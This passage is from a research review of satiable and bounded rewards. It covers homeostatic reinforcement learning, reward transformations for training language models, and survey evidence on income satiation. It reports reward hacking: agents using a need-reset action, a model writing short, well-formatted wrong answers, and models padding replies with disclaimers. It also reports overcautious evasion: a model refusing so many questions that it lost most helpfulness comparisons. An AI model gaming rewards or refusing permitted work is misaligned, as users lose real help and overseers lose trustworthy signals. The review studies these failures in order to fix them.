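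Pitis proves that no Markovian reward can represent a combination of objectives if every objective counts and their discount factors may differ. The proof assumes that each objective and the combination satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, that today's preferences about tomorrow's actions match the preferences held tomorrow, and that the combination is indifferent between two options whenever every objective is. The difficulty disappears when all the discount factors are equal, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model.

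To fix this, Pitis proposes adding one number per objective to the state. In the example, these numbers can record how far each objective has already been discounted. On the second day, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the agent works, as it had planned. However, its behaviour now depends on when it started, so two agents in the same kitchen with the same hunger may act differently because one began a day earlier.

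In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Michael Bowling and colleagues gave conditions for a scalar reward to suffice. Preferences over uncertain histories must be complete, transitive and continuous. They must also satisfy independence, meaning that mixing the same chance of a third prospect into each of two others does not change which of the two is preferred. The last condition, which concerns time, is that putting the same step before each of two futures may strengthen or weaken the preference between them only by a factor that does not depend on the futures.

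Satiation can violate the condition about time. Lunch reduces the difference in value between having dinner soon afterwards and skipping it, but doesn't change the difference between going to a concert and staying at home, so no single factor fits both. If the history includes hunger, the violation disappears, because dinner on a full stomach and dinner on an empty one then count as different events with different rewards.

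### The dispute over scalar reward

In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a single reward signal could produce most or all of the abilities that researchers associate with intelligence. They argued that a scalar can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to maximise its consumption of food.

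Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022). They accepted that agents might maximise reward but argued that the reward should be a vector, with one entry per objective. An agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt when priorities change, whereas one that has only received the total may have to learn again. They also thought training a general AI system on a scalar would be too likely to lead to unsafe or unethical behaviour.

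A squirrel that maximised its food consumption would keep eating when full, but one rewarded for reducing its hunger would stop. Silver and colleagues can therefore keep a single scalar reward by including satiation in the state. Skalse and Abate's theorem shows that they also need a suitable state to handle risk. Vamplew and colleagues' argument about changing priorities still holds, because an agent can't tell from its hunger and thirst levels that its designer has just changed a set point. The designer could make the set points inputs too, but would have to vary them during training.

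Evidence from animals supports learning a separate value for each type of reward, as the model in *Reward Bases* does. The paper's results are consistent with studies in which similar models described the behaviour of primates and rodents well. With separate values, an animal that has learned where salt is can start looking for it as soon as it needs salt. But the animal still has to choose one action, so the model adds the values into a single number.

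### One learner or one for each need

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) compared the two designs on a simulated grid with four resources. Each resource raised one internal level, which started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. The agent could see all four levels and the resources in the nine squares around it, and it had 30,000 steps to learn.

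One agent used a single neural network, and its reward was the fall in the overall drive. The other used four networks, one for each need, and each network's reward was the fall in that need's own drive. This agent chose a move by adding up the four networks' values for each direction. Each agent had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

The agent with four networks brought its levels to their set points sooner than the agent with one. The single network did better the longer it spent making random moves at the start, up to 10,000 steps, but the four networks did at least as well as its best versions with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues think each network's choices provide exploration for the others. When hunger determines where the agent goes, the thirst network learns about a part of the grid it would not have chosen to visit.

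Halfway through another test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed the fourth level at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The agent with four networks kept its other three levels steady, but in the agent with a single network, those levels drifted and did not clearly recover. The researchers attribute the difference to the separation of the networks.

The reward formulas may also explain the result. With the exponents used, 4 and 2, each separate network minimises a squared deviation, while the single network minimises the square root of a sum of fourth powers. When one level is stuck 15 units from its set point, correcting a deviation of 1 unit in another need earns the single network only about 0.002, whereas one of the four separate networks earns 1 for the same correction. Rewarding a single network for the fall in the sum of squared deviations would show how much of the advantage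 comes from having separate learners.

A later article, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), also credits the modular design with helping agents adapt. It suggests that the same principles may explain why people have long described themselves as having several selves.

Other researchers have kept one learner and changed the formula that combines the objectives. In *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (2022), Benjamin Smith, Robert Klassert and Roland Pihlakas tried functions with diminishing returns for gains and rapidly growing penalties for losses. The most successful was ln(1 + x) for a gain of x and 1 − eˣ for a loss of x. A gain of 3 in one objective then counts as 1.4 and a loss of 3 in another as −19, so an agent will rarely accept such a trade. On three of four gridworld tasks, agents using this function learned faster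 than agents using an established threshold-based method, and both performed equally well in the end.

The tasks in that study tested trade-offs between a goal and side effects rather than bodily needs. Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö have since built gridworld benchmarks that focus on homeostatic and bounded objectives. One failure these benchmarks test for is an agent continuing to consume a resource after reaching its target.

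### When the agent can reset its own needs

Some researchers see bounded rewards as safer because an agent gains little from pursuing them to extremes. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether bounding rewards protects them from tampering. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world within 640 steps. They received a reward for reaching the goal and also had three needs that grew over time: seeing new views, picking up objects and opening doors. The sum of the squared needs was called the drive, and the agents received a second reward equal to the fall in this drive. Each need started at 0.5, so the drive started at 0.75.

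In half of the training runs, Metoyer gave the agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Only 2 of the 80 runs with this action learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, with a locked door and a ball to pick up, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with the action and 20 of 20 without it.

This behaviour did not maximise reward. By the same algebra as in Keramati and Gutkin's proof, an agent can never get more than the starting drive of 0.75 from its needs in an episode, however often it resets them. Metoyer calculated returns for 200 layouts of each task and found that on every layout an agent could get at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. The trained agents got about 0.7. They collected 93–96% of the reward available from their needs but opened the door in only 14–17% of episodes, and their actions remained close to random.

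Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random presses the reset button about once in seven steps, which is enough to keep its needs low. It therefore gets nearly all the available relief before it has learned anything, and the frequent small rewards from resetting may drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal.

On the first task, under one common training setting, 11 of 20 runs succeeded with the goal reward alone. Adding the needs without the reset action raised this to 20, but when both were added, only 1 run succeeded. A penalty of 0.01 for each reset raised that to only 3, and a penalty of 0.1 raised it to 20.

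Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep resetting their needs at a charge of 0.1 and that about 3 of the 20 runs would succeed. This was one of 9 hypotheses that the results did not support, out of 23 registered before the runs. Another was that growing needs would make agents learn faster by putting them under time pressure. The typical agent with growing needs first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, compared with 283,000 for agents whose needs did not grow, but the difference was not statistically significant.

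Metoyer made two more failed predictions about agents that repeatedly dropped a key and picked it up again to satisfy the need to grasp things. In the first task, this habit became more common as needs grew faster, reaching 18 of 20 runs at a growth rate of 1/30 per step. He expected the same pattern in the second task and predicted that 12 of 20 runs would end this way at the highest rate, but none did. He also suspected that agents fell into the habit before they had found the goal, but starting them near the goal early in training did not reduce it. The habit appeared in 10 of 20 runs with this change and 9 of 20 without it.

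The study covers two small tasks and one learning algorithm, and Metoyer made the comparison with the best possible returns after seeing the results. It still distinguishes two ways a reward for satiable needs can fail. The reward may favour the wrong behaviour, as a fixed reward per meal does, or the agent may fail to learn the right behaviour even though the reward favours it. The telescoping proof rules out only the first failure, and only while the recorded levels reflect the agent's real condition. If the agent can reset the record, its drive may be zero while it is still hungry.

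## Training language models with rewards that level off

Developers who train a chatbot usually score each finished answer, so they don't have to track hunger or thirst from one step to the next, but they still have to combine several scores. Many use one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and some add automatic checks of format or length. They usually combine these scores in a weighted sum, which is the plain total applied to rewards instead of amounts, so an extra point of harmlessness counts the same whether the answer was dangerous or already perfectly safe.

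### How a surplus hides a deficit

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, give an example that compares two answers with one reference answer for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. A balanced answer would beat each reference 90% of the time. An evasive answer would beat the harmlessness reference 99% of the time but the helpfulness reference only 45% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if an answer beats a reference with probability p, its reward is ln(p / (1 − p)) higher than the reference's.

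| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 2.20 | 2.20 | 4.39 |
| Evasive | −0.20 | 4.60 | 4.39 |

The sums are equal, so training on them does not favor the balanced answer over the evasive one. But if people judge the two components independently, the balanced answer has an 81% chance of beating both references, compared with only 45% for the evasive answer.

The evasive answer ties because Bradley–Terry rewards keep growing as the win rate approaches 100%. Raising a win rate from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the reward, about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. If the reference is already good, readers would barely notice the first improvement, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably. RLHF still responds strongly to it. Training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If that penalty has a weight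 of 1, an extra 2.3 of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to another answer's by about ten.

### The Inada transformation

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reshape rewards before adding them. Each component has a threshold τ, above which an answer counts as satisfactory. In the version they chose, a reward r becomes

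f(r) = ln(r − τ + 1) if r is above τ,

f(r) = β(r − τ) if r is at or below τ.

Each point above the threshold adds less than the one before, and each point short of it subtracts β. The function is similar in shape to the one that worked best in the gridworlds of Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas.

The name comes from the Inada conditions, which economists impose on utility functions. The first three are that more of a good is always better, that each unit adds less than the last, and that the gain from another unit shrinks towards zero as the amount grows without limit. The fourth is that the gain becomes infinitely large as the amount approaches zero. The transformation meets the first three conditions above the threshold, so it has diminishing returns there but no satiation point. Below the threshold it is a straight line of slope β, so it does not meet the fourth.

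Suppose τ = 0 and β = 2. One answer scores 4 on helpfulness and −2 on harmlessness, and another scores 1 on each, so both total 2 before any transformation. If a developer transforms only the harmlessness reward, the first answer gets 4 − 4 = 0 and the second gets 1 + ln 2 ≈ 1.69. Transforming both rewards widens the gap, with the first answer getting −2.39 and the second 1.39.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters. They trained the two reward models on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which people compared two final replies to the same conversation. They transformed only the harmlessness reward because they wanted a less harmful model that was no less helpful. After trying 24 combinations of settings on validation data, they chose β = 2, τ = 0 and the logarithm. They then used a larger model, Gemma 2 27B,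 to compare the trained model's answers with those of a model trained on the plain sum.

Excluding ties, this automated rater preferred the transformed model in 75% of harmlessness comparisons and 52% of helpfulness comparisons. But 55% of the harmlessness comparisons were ties. Counting each tie as half a win lowers the harmlessness figure to 61% and leaves the helpfulness figure at 52%.

The model trained on the plain sum of rewards learned behaviors that earned reward without helping users. When a user asked how to check a surge protector, the model's reply included a request for clarification, a line saying it hoped this had helped, a smiley face and a statement that it was not a doctor.

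### Which part of the curve does the work

Maura-Rivero and colleagues then removed the flattening and the extra penalty in turn. The table gives win rates against the plain sum, first excluding ties and then counting each tie as half a win.

| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Harmlessness, with ties | Helpfulness, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty and flattening | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
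| Penalty only | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Flattening only | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

Removing the flattening made the model somewhat less harmless and somewhat more helpful. Removing the extra penalty had a much larger effect. Without it, the model avoided answering so many questions that it lost 93% of the helpfulness comparisons that were not ties.

These results give little support to the claim that satiation itself improves training. With the penalty alone, every point above the threshold counts in full, so the reward never levels off. Its two win rates average 0.625, against 0.635 for the full formula, and with ties the penalty alone is slightly ahead, by 0.58 to 0.565. The improvement seems to come from counting a point of shortfall for more than a point of surplus, which a developer could do even for someone who never has enough. None of the settings had a true plateau, so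 it remains open whether one would do better.

The comparison is also noisy. With β = 1 and no flattening, the formula reduces to r − τ, so changing τ only adds a constant to every reward and cannot change which behaviour is best. But three runs that differed from the plain sum only in this constant had win rates on the validation data between 0.48 and 0.68 for harmlessness and between 0.50 and 0.65 for helpfulness. A difference of 0.1 between two runs is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

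The formula doesn't explain why the helpfulness win rate of 0.07 is so far outside that range. Flattening the harmlessness reward reduces the reward for very cautious answers, which should make a model less evasive. Raising β, which sets the size of the penalty, from 2 to 3 should discourage harmful answers, yet the harmlessness win rate on the validation data fell from 0.77 to 0.59 with flattening and from 0.65 to 0.25 without it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues acknowledge that the method is somewhat sensitive to its settings.

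### Setting the threshold for each prompt

In their earlier paper, Wang and colleagues had used a smoother curve:

u = ln σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in reward into a probability. The transformed reward u is the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats the reference. Raising r from 2 below the reference to equal with it adds 1.43. The next 2 points add 0.57 and the 2 after that add 0.11. The curve approaches 0 but never reaches it, so it too has diminishing returns, though with an upper limit.

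Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the chance that an answer beats every reference, if people judge the components independently. In the example above, the balanced answer scores ln 0.81 = −0.21 and the evasive answer scores ln 0.45 = −0.80. Training with a penalty weight of 1 favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, whereas the plain sum favoured neither.

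The reference has to represent a good answer that the model can achieve. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they had the starting model write 64 answers to each prompt and set the reference at the 85th percentile of their rewards. When they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on either component alone, the transformed reward beat the raw one at every distance from the starting model. It produced fewer very low and very high rewards. The model also relied less on two easy tricks for raising reward, formatting answers as lists and telling people to consult a professional.

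Wang and colleagues also tested both components together without further training, by drawing up to 191 answers from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest combined reward. The transformed sum again more often picked answers above the starting model's median on both components. This result is useful because a model that is not being trained has little opportunity to learn tricks that raise the reward. They attribute the advantage mainly to the way the formula combines components. This test is better evidence for levelling off than the Gemma ablation, although both the rewards and the measure of success came from models trained on the same kind of data.

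When Wang and colleagues applied the curve with a reference reward of 0 for every prompt, results were worse than with the raw reward. They explain that people compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the reward, which can differ from one prompt to the next. A threshold of 0 may be very strict for one prompt and very lax for another.

This objection applies to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, who use τ = 0 throughout. They describe a single threshold, chosen by experiment, as more principled and scalable than one that depends on context. But they compared their method only with the plain sum, so their results don't settle the disagreement.

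*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the probability of beating the reference as the reward, without taking the logarithm. It attributes its stable training to this reward staying between 0 and 1. But the probability levels off at the bottom as well as the top. An answer whose chance of beating the reference falls from 1% to 0.1% loses only 0.009 of reward, compared with 2.3 under the logarithm. The logarithm seems the better choice for a component such as harmlessness, where the worst answers matter most.

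### Thresholds that depend on each other

A developer may also want a reward to stop growing because it has stopped measuring anything useful. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the wording of a reply matched a human reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. When they trained on either reward alone, the quality of the replies rose and then fell as the reward kept increasing. They call the turning point a proxy point. The curve resembles a preference with an ideal point, but quality falls because the reward is a faulty measure, not because readers have had too much.

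The proxy point for one reward depended on the value of the other. Moskovitz and colleagues fitted a surface to quality as a function of both rewards, and it peaked at a different pair of values from the proxy points found for each reward separately. Training also gave better results with thresholds taken from the joint peak than with thresholds found one reward at a time. A formula in which each component levels off at its own fixed amount leaves out this dependence, as it does for the hiker whose satiation point for food depends on how much water she has.

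Moskovitz and colleagues' most successful method keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while holding each reward at its threshold. The weight on a reward rises while the reward is below its threshold and falls, below zero if necessary, while the reward is above it. Raising or lowering the thresholds by 10% made the final results worse. They also tried penalising the squared distance from each threshold, the ideal-point formula that Pihlakas recommends. This did worse than the best two methods with adjustable weights, and they suspect the difference came from adjusting the weights during training.

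All this required some access to the true measure of quality, which in these experiments was an average of automatic scores for vocabulary and variety. The experiments did not collect people's preferences between replies. Because the study used only two rewards and one small model, it shows that proxy points can depend on each other but not how often they do.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) continues work on the constrained approach, in which training maximises one objective while keeping each of the others above a minimum. Once a policy meets the minimum for an objective, exceeding it adds no reward, so in effect the reward for that objective levels off.

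### When the easy rewards fill up first

Even when each reward is capped, a high score on one can still mask a low score on another. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, each ranging from 0 to 1, for a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length.

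Between training steps 35 and 40, the summed reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, out of a possible 2. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, because such an answer earns 2 points, while a correct answer that breaks the format and length rules earns only 1. Yuan and colleagues call this aggregation-induced reward hacking, because it can happen even when every reward measures something worthwhile.

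The training algorithm made it hard for the model to recover. Under group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model writes a group of answers to each problem (eight here), and training reinforces those whose reward is above the group's average. If all eight are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, so that reward can't guide the model toward better answers.

Yuan and colleagues' remedy is to recalculate the weights during training. A component gains weight if its reward is low on average compared with the others, fluctuates, or has stopped improving. The table shows average scores out of 100 on three sets of mathematics problems.

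| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal, fixed weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| Adaptive weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Fixed weights produced the model with the highest plain total, but it solved fewer problems than it had before training. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other component raised accuracy to only 45.9, still below its level before training.

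Much of the damage was specific to GRPO. With two other training algorithms, equal fixed weights gave accuracies of 52.5 and 54.3, and adaptive weights raised these by about 5 and 3 points. Adaptive weights also helped less when the reward components were correlated. On open-ended questions with rewards for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, they raised the average score only from 78.9 to 79.5 for the same model.

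Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, tie the weights directly to how full each reward is. They multiply a component's chosen weight w by

(1 − s)ᵏ,

where s is the average reward in the current batch of answers as a share of the possible range, and k sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose format is at 95% of its range and accuracy at 30%. With equal initial weights and k = 0.75, accuracy ends up with about seven times the weight of format.

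The method applies these weights after standardising each reward within its group of answers, a step taken from GDPO. Standardising stops a reward with a large spread from dominating the others, but it also magnifies small differences. If seven of eight answers have the right format, the one failure still scores far below the rest, even though the model has nearly mastered the format. The factor (1 − s)ᵏ offsets this magnification.

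On mathematics problems, the method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons, each based on one training run per method. It exceeded the length budget more often in 10 of the 15, though never in more than 1.7% of answers. In a separate test with two or three runs per method, it averaged 49.9% accuracy, compared with 42.6% for GDPO and 47.4% for SAW, the best of the other adaptive methods. The 2.5-point lead over SAW is only slightly larger than the variation between runs. The untrained model reached 47.8%, so the main gain over it was brevity, with answers averaging 856 tokens instead of 2,212. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

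On four programming benchmarks, the model's programs passed more tests than GDPO's on three and fewer on the fourth. They also crashed or failed to compile more often than GDPO's on three of the four, and equally often on the other. Wang, Chen and colleagues note that their method does not guarantee that the model will keep what it has already learned.

### Saturated rewards and satisfied readers

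In the work on adaptive weights, saturation describes the state of training. The quantity s is an average over a model's recent answers and rises as the model improves. A satiation point instead describes a person and does not change with the model's performance.

Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. Suppose a developer adds a warmth reward that runs from 0 to 3 units to a system serving the three groups in the earlier example. When the average answer has 1 unit of warmth, s is one-third, so with k = 1 the reward keeps two-thirds of its weight and training continues to push for more warmth, even though groups 1 and 2 already have enough. When the average reaches 3 units, the weight falls to zero, although group 3 would gain from a fourth unit.

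The average can also hide people who have too little. If 95% of answers are safe, a safety reward based on the average is close to saturated and loses most of its weight, even though some people still get unsafe answers. The Inada and log-sigmoid curves avoid this because they apply to each answer separately, so an unsafe answer gets the full penalty no matter how safe the others are.

None of these experiments measured when people had had enough. Maura-Rivero and colleagues set their threshold using an automated rater's verdicts, and Wang, Nagpal and colleagues based theirs on stock refusals and the starting model's own answers. Moskovitz and colleagues used automatic scores, and Wang, Chen and colleagues used the top of each reward's range. Even so, these choices may well improve training.

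All of the methods also give each component one threshold for everybody. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues let theirs vary from prompt to prompt, but two people who ask the same question about a tax form still get the same threshold. In the three-group example, a developer who scores answers with group 1's satiation points will choose answer X, which gives group 2 a utility of 1 when it could have had 2.1. With group 2's satiation points, the developer will choose Y, and group 1 loses 0.9 while group 3 loses 1.2. With no caps, as group 3 would want, the developer will choose Z, as under the plain total. Changing the shape of the curve cannot fix this as long as every group shares the same threshold.

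## Evidence that satiation points differ between groups

The harm from giving everybody one threshold depends on how far apart people's satiation points are. Researchers have studied this most closely for income, using two kinds of survey question. Questions about life evaluation or life satisfaction ask people to rate their lives as a whole, often from 0 to 10. Questions about emotional well-being ask about feelings such as enjoyment or worry, right now or over the previous day.

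### Income thresholds by region and education

Jebb, Tay and colleagues (2018), in *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, used the Gallup World Poll, which had surveyed over 1.7 million people. They fitted flexible curves to the answers and looked for the income at which each curve levelled off. Worldwide, life evaluation stopped rising at $95,000 a year and positive feelings at $60,000, while negative feelings stopped falling at $75,000. They adjusted incomes for local prices and divided them by the square root of household size, so a household of four would need $190,000 to reach the threshold for life evaluation.

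| Group | Threshold for life evaluation | Predicted rating at the threshold | Average rating above it | Share of people above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | $95,000 | 7.58 | 7.40 | 1.1% |
| Northern America | $105,000 | 7.98 | 7.79 | 10.0% |
| Western Europe | $100,000 | 7.75 | 7.59 | 2.5% |
| East Asia | $110,000 | 7.04 | 6.61 | 1.3% |
| Latin America | $35,000 | 7.57 | 7.41 | 1.1% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $40,000 | 6.04 | 6.06 | 0.3% |
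| Low education | $70,000 | 6.92 | 6.75 | 0.4% |
| Moderate education | $85,000 | 7.42 | 7.26 | 1.1% |
| High education | $115,000 | 7.81 | 7.62 | 2.2% |

Regional thresholds range from $35,000 in Latin America to $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand. They tend to be higher in richer regions, although the Middle East and North Africa, at $115,000, is an exception. More educated people also have higher thresholds for both feelings and life evaluation. The difference between men and women is much smaller, with life evaluation thresholds of $90,000 for men and $100,000 for women.

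In five regions (Eastern Europe and the four in the table other than sub-Saharan Africa), people above the threshold rated their lives clearly lower than the curve predicts for people at the threshold. This would suggest an ideal point for income rather than a plateau, but the drops are only 0.14 to 0.43 points on a 0–10 scale. They may also be overestimated, because a chance bump in the data can create a peak in the fitted curve, and ratings beyond that peak will then look like a drop.

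The thresholds are based on few people. The sub-Saharan African threshold is based on 686 people with incomes above $40,000, in a region where the median was about $3,300. The thresholds also depend on the choice of curve. A curve that could change shape at six points put the threshold for negative feelings in Western Europe at $95,000, but Jebb and colleagues judged that this curve followed stray values too closely. A curve that could change shape at four points put the threshold at $50,000.

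Other analyses of the same poll found no threshold. Kudrna and Kushlev (2022), in *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy*, cite two that smoothed the data differently and found neither satiation nor a fall in life evaluation. Li and Managi (2023), in *Income raises human well-being indefinitely, but age consistently slashes it*, analysed 1.6 million observations from the poll with a model of how income might affect well-being, such as through better food and shelter. They concluded that rising income keeps improving life evaluation, but by progressively smaller amounts. Their model depends on causal assumptions, some of which they could not test.

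*Subjective well-being, happiness and income*, published by the French statistics office INSEE, supports satiation but finds thresholds that differ by country. Using five surveys, it puts the thresholds for life satisfaction at €30,000 in France, €40,000 in Germany, €45,000 in the United Kingdom, €60,000 in Australia and €80,000 in the United States. Satiation was only partial in Australia and the United States, presumably meaning that life satisfaction kept rising above the threshold, but more slowly. Emotional well-being tended to level off at €25,000 to €30,000 in every country except the United States.

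The two sets of estimates differ on the gaps between groups as well as on the levels. In the INSEE study, France's threshold is less than half that of the United States, whereas Jebb and colleagues found almost the same threshold in Western Europe and Northern America. Different definitions of income may explain part of this discrepancy. A developer or policymaker who wanted a threshold for each group would still get very different numbers depending on which estimates they used.

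### Thresholds that move

A group's threshold can also change over time. Morris, Kettlewell and Glozier (2021), in *The increasing cost of happiness*, studied Australian households from 2001 to 2019. For each year, they fitted two straight lines relating well-being to income, which met at an income estimated from the data. For emotional well-being, that income rose faster than prices. Above it, emotional well-being still increased with income, at roughly a quarter to a fifth of the earlier slope, which indicates diminishing returns rather than a plateau. For life satisfaction, the two-line model was not reliably better than a single straight line.

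Social comparison may help explain why thresholds differ between places and times. Quispe-Torreblanca, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Inequality and Social Rank*, propose that life satisfaction depends on where a person's income ranks in her society. Incomes are closer together in a more equal country, so the same rise in income moves her past more people and should increase her satisfaction more. They found this pattern in both the World Values Survey and the Gallup poll. The gain in life satisfaction associated with a 10% rise in income was more than twice as large in a country with low inequality as in one with high inequality.

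If rank were all that mattered, satisfaction would have to level off near the top. A woman who earns more than 98% of people can pass only the remaining 2%, however much her income grows. Her threshold would also depend on what everyone else earns, and would double if all incomes doubled. That would fit the higher thresholds in richer regions and the rising bend in Australia. It would also mean that no fixed income is "enough" for her, and that a utility function of her own income alone would leave out something she cares about.

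### The dispute over emotional well-being

The best-known threshold comes from Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, who reported in 2010 that emotional well-being in the United States stopped improving at a household income of about $75,000. They used more than 450,000 responses to yes/no questions about the previous day. *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) used about 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed Americans, who were prompted on their phones at random moments to rate how they felt on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, with almost the same slope below and above $80,000. Each doubling of income was therefore associated with about the same gain in well-being, so there were diminishing returns to income but no satiation point.

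Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They ranked the people in each income bracket by happiness and compared people at the same rank across brackets. At the 15th percentile, a doubling of income was associated with a rise in happiness of about 1.3 points out of 100 below $100,000, but only about 0.2 above it. At the 30th percentile, the rises were about 0.9 and 0.8 points. At the 85th percentile, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it. The researchers suggest that high income does little to relieve miseries such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression.

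This is evidence that income relates to happiness differently among happy and unhappy people, but it does not identify a group with its own satiation point. The unhappiest 15% at $50,000 and the unhappiest 15% at $200,000 are different people, and the researchers group them by happiness, the outcome they are trying to explain, so nobody could sort people this way without already knowing how happy they were. The differences in happiness between incomes are also small, with median happiness only about five points higher at $250,000 than at $15,000.

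Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objected that Killingsworth and colleagues had taken the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 study and adjusted it for inflation instead of estimating it. They fitted separate lines below and above $100,000 and did not require the lines to meet. For the unhappiest people, this produced a sudden jump in happiness there, which a plateau does not explain. When Arslan let the data determine the shape, a curve did not predict clearly better than a straight line. If happiness flattened among unhappy people at all, it did so above $200,000, where there were few observations. Killingsworth and colleagues do not seem to have published a reply.

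Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the two separate lines but searched for the threshold that best fitted the same data, which lay between $175,000 and $250,000. Above it, well-being was flat on average and at each of the five happiness ranks he examined. But only three income brackets, with about 9% of the sample, lie above the threshold, and this kind of search will also find a threshold when the true relationship has no break. Bennedsen calls for more research before drawing a definite conclusion.

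Different analyses of the phone data have supported a steady rise in happiness with income, a plateau at $100,000 for unhappy people, and a plateau near $200,000 for everybody. The data are good evidence against a general plateau at $75,000, but they are much weaker evidence about incomes above $200,000 and do not establish a satiation point for any group.

### How surveys can create or hide a plateau

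Yes/no questions can make well-being appear to level off when it is still rising. Suppose people's happiness follows a bell curve and everyone above a certain level answers yes. If 84% answer yes and everybody's happiness then rises by half a standard deviation, the share becomes 93%. Two more equal rises bring it to only 98% and then 99%. Killingsworth notes that in the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of responses from even the poorest people already had the top score for positive feelings. On his continuous scale, only 5.5% of responses were at the top.

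Killingsworth and colleagues conclude that the 2010 questions measured unhappiness well but could not distinguish degrees of happiness. The same problem could distort comparisons between groups. If a cheerful group reaches the top of the scale at a lower income than a gloomy one, it will appear to have a lower satiation point even if both groups keep getting happier as their incomes rise.

People may also use the same scale differently. If one person calls a comfortable life an 8 and another calls it a 6, their answers will rise with income at different rates even when their lives improve equally. But if a person's well-being really stops rising at some income, her answers will stop rising there too, as long as she never gives a better life a lower rating. So differences in scale use can change how steep her curve is without moving a true satiation point. They can, however, change where an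 average levels off. When the spread of answers changes with income, stretching part of the scale can turn a flat average into a rising one.

Averages also hide satiation in individuals. Suppose every person's well-being rises with income up to her own satiation point and then stays flat. Everybody needs at least 1 unit of income, half of people need more than 2, a quarter need more than 4, and in general a share 1/x need more than x. The average well-being at an income of x is then

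1 + ln(x), for x of at least 1.

Each doubling of income adds about 0.69 to the average, so the average rises in a straight line with the logarithm of income. Far fewer people gain from going from 4 units to 8 than from 1 to 2, but those who do can gain from more units, so the average rises by the same amount. A steady rise like the one Killingsworth found is therefore compatible with everyone having a satiation point. A flat average also doesn't show that everyone is satiated, since some people may be gaining while others lose.

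Most of these studies compare different people at different incomes rather than following the same people as their incomes change. High earners may differ from others in health or temperament, and they may have given up something to earn more. Killingsworth found that people with higher incomes more often said they had too little time. Among people equally short of time, income was more strongly related to well-being. A curve that flattens at high incomes could therefore mean that people have less time, not that they have enough money.

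Another difficulty, Arslan points out, is that surveys often record income before tax, though only the money people can spend is likely to make them happier. If an extra $10,000 before tax leaves one person with $8,000 and another with $5,000, the first person's well-being will seem to respond more strongly to income even if both value after-tax income equally. Countries with different taxes and benefits could therefore have different curves relating income to well-being even if their people want the same things.

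Grouping incomes into brackets risks producing differences by chance. In American time-diary data, Kudrna and Kushlev found no meaningful relationship between income and daily happiness when they treated income as continuous. When they compared 16 brackets, people earning $35,000 to $40,000 were happier than people earning $150,000 or more, by 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 6. But 16 brackets allow 120 pairwise comparisons, and some would probably show notable differences by chance. The curves that Kudrna and Kushlev fitted to the same data showed no overall relationship.

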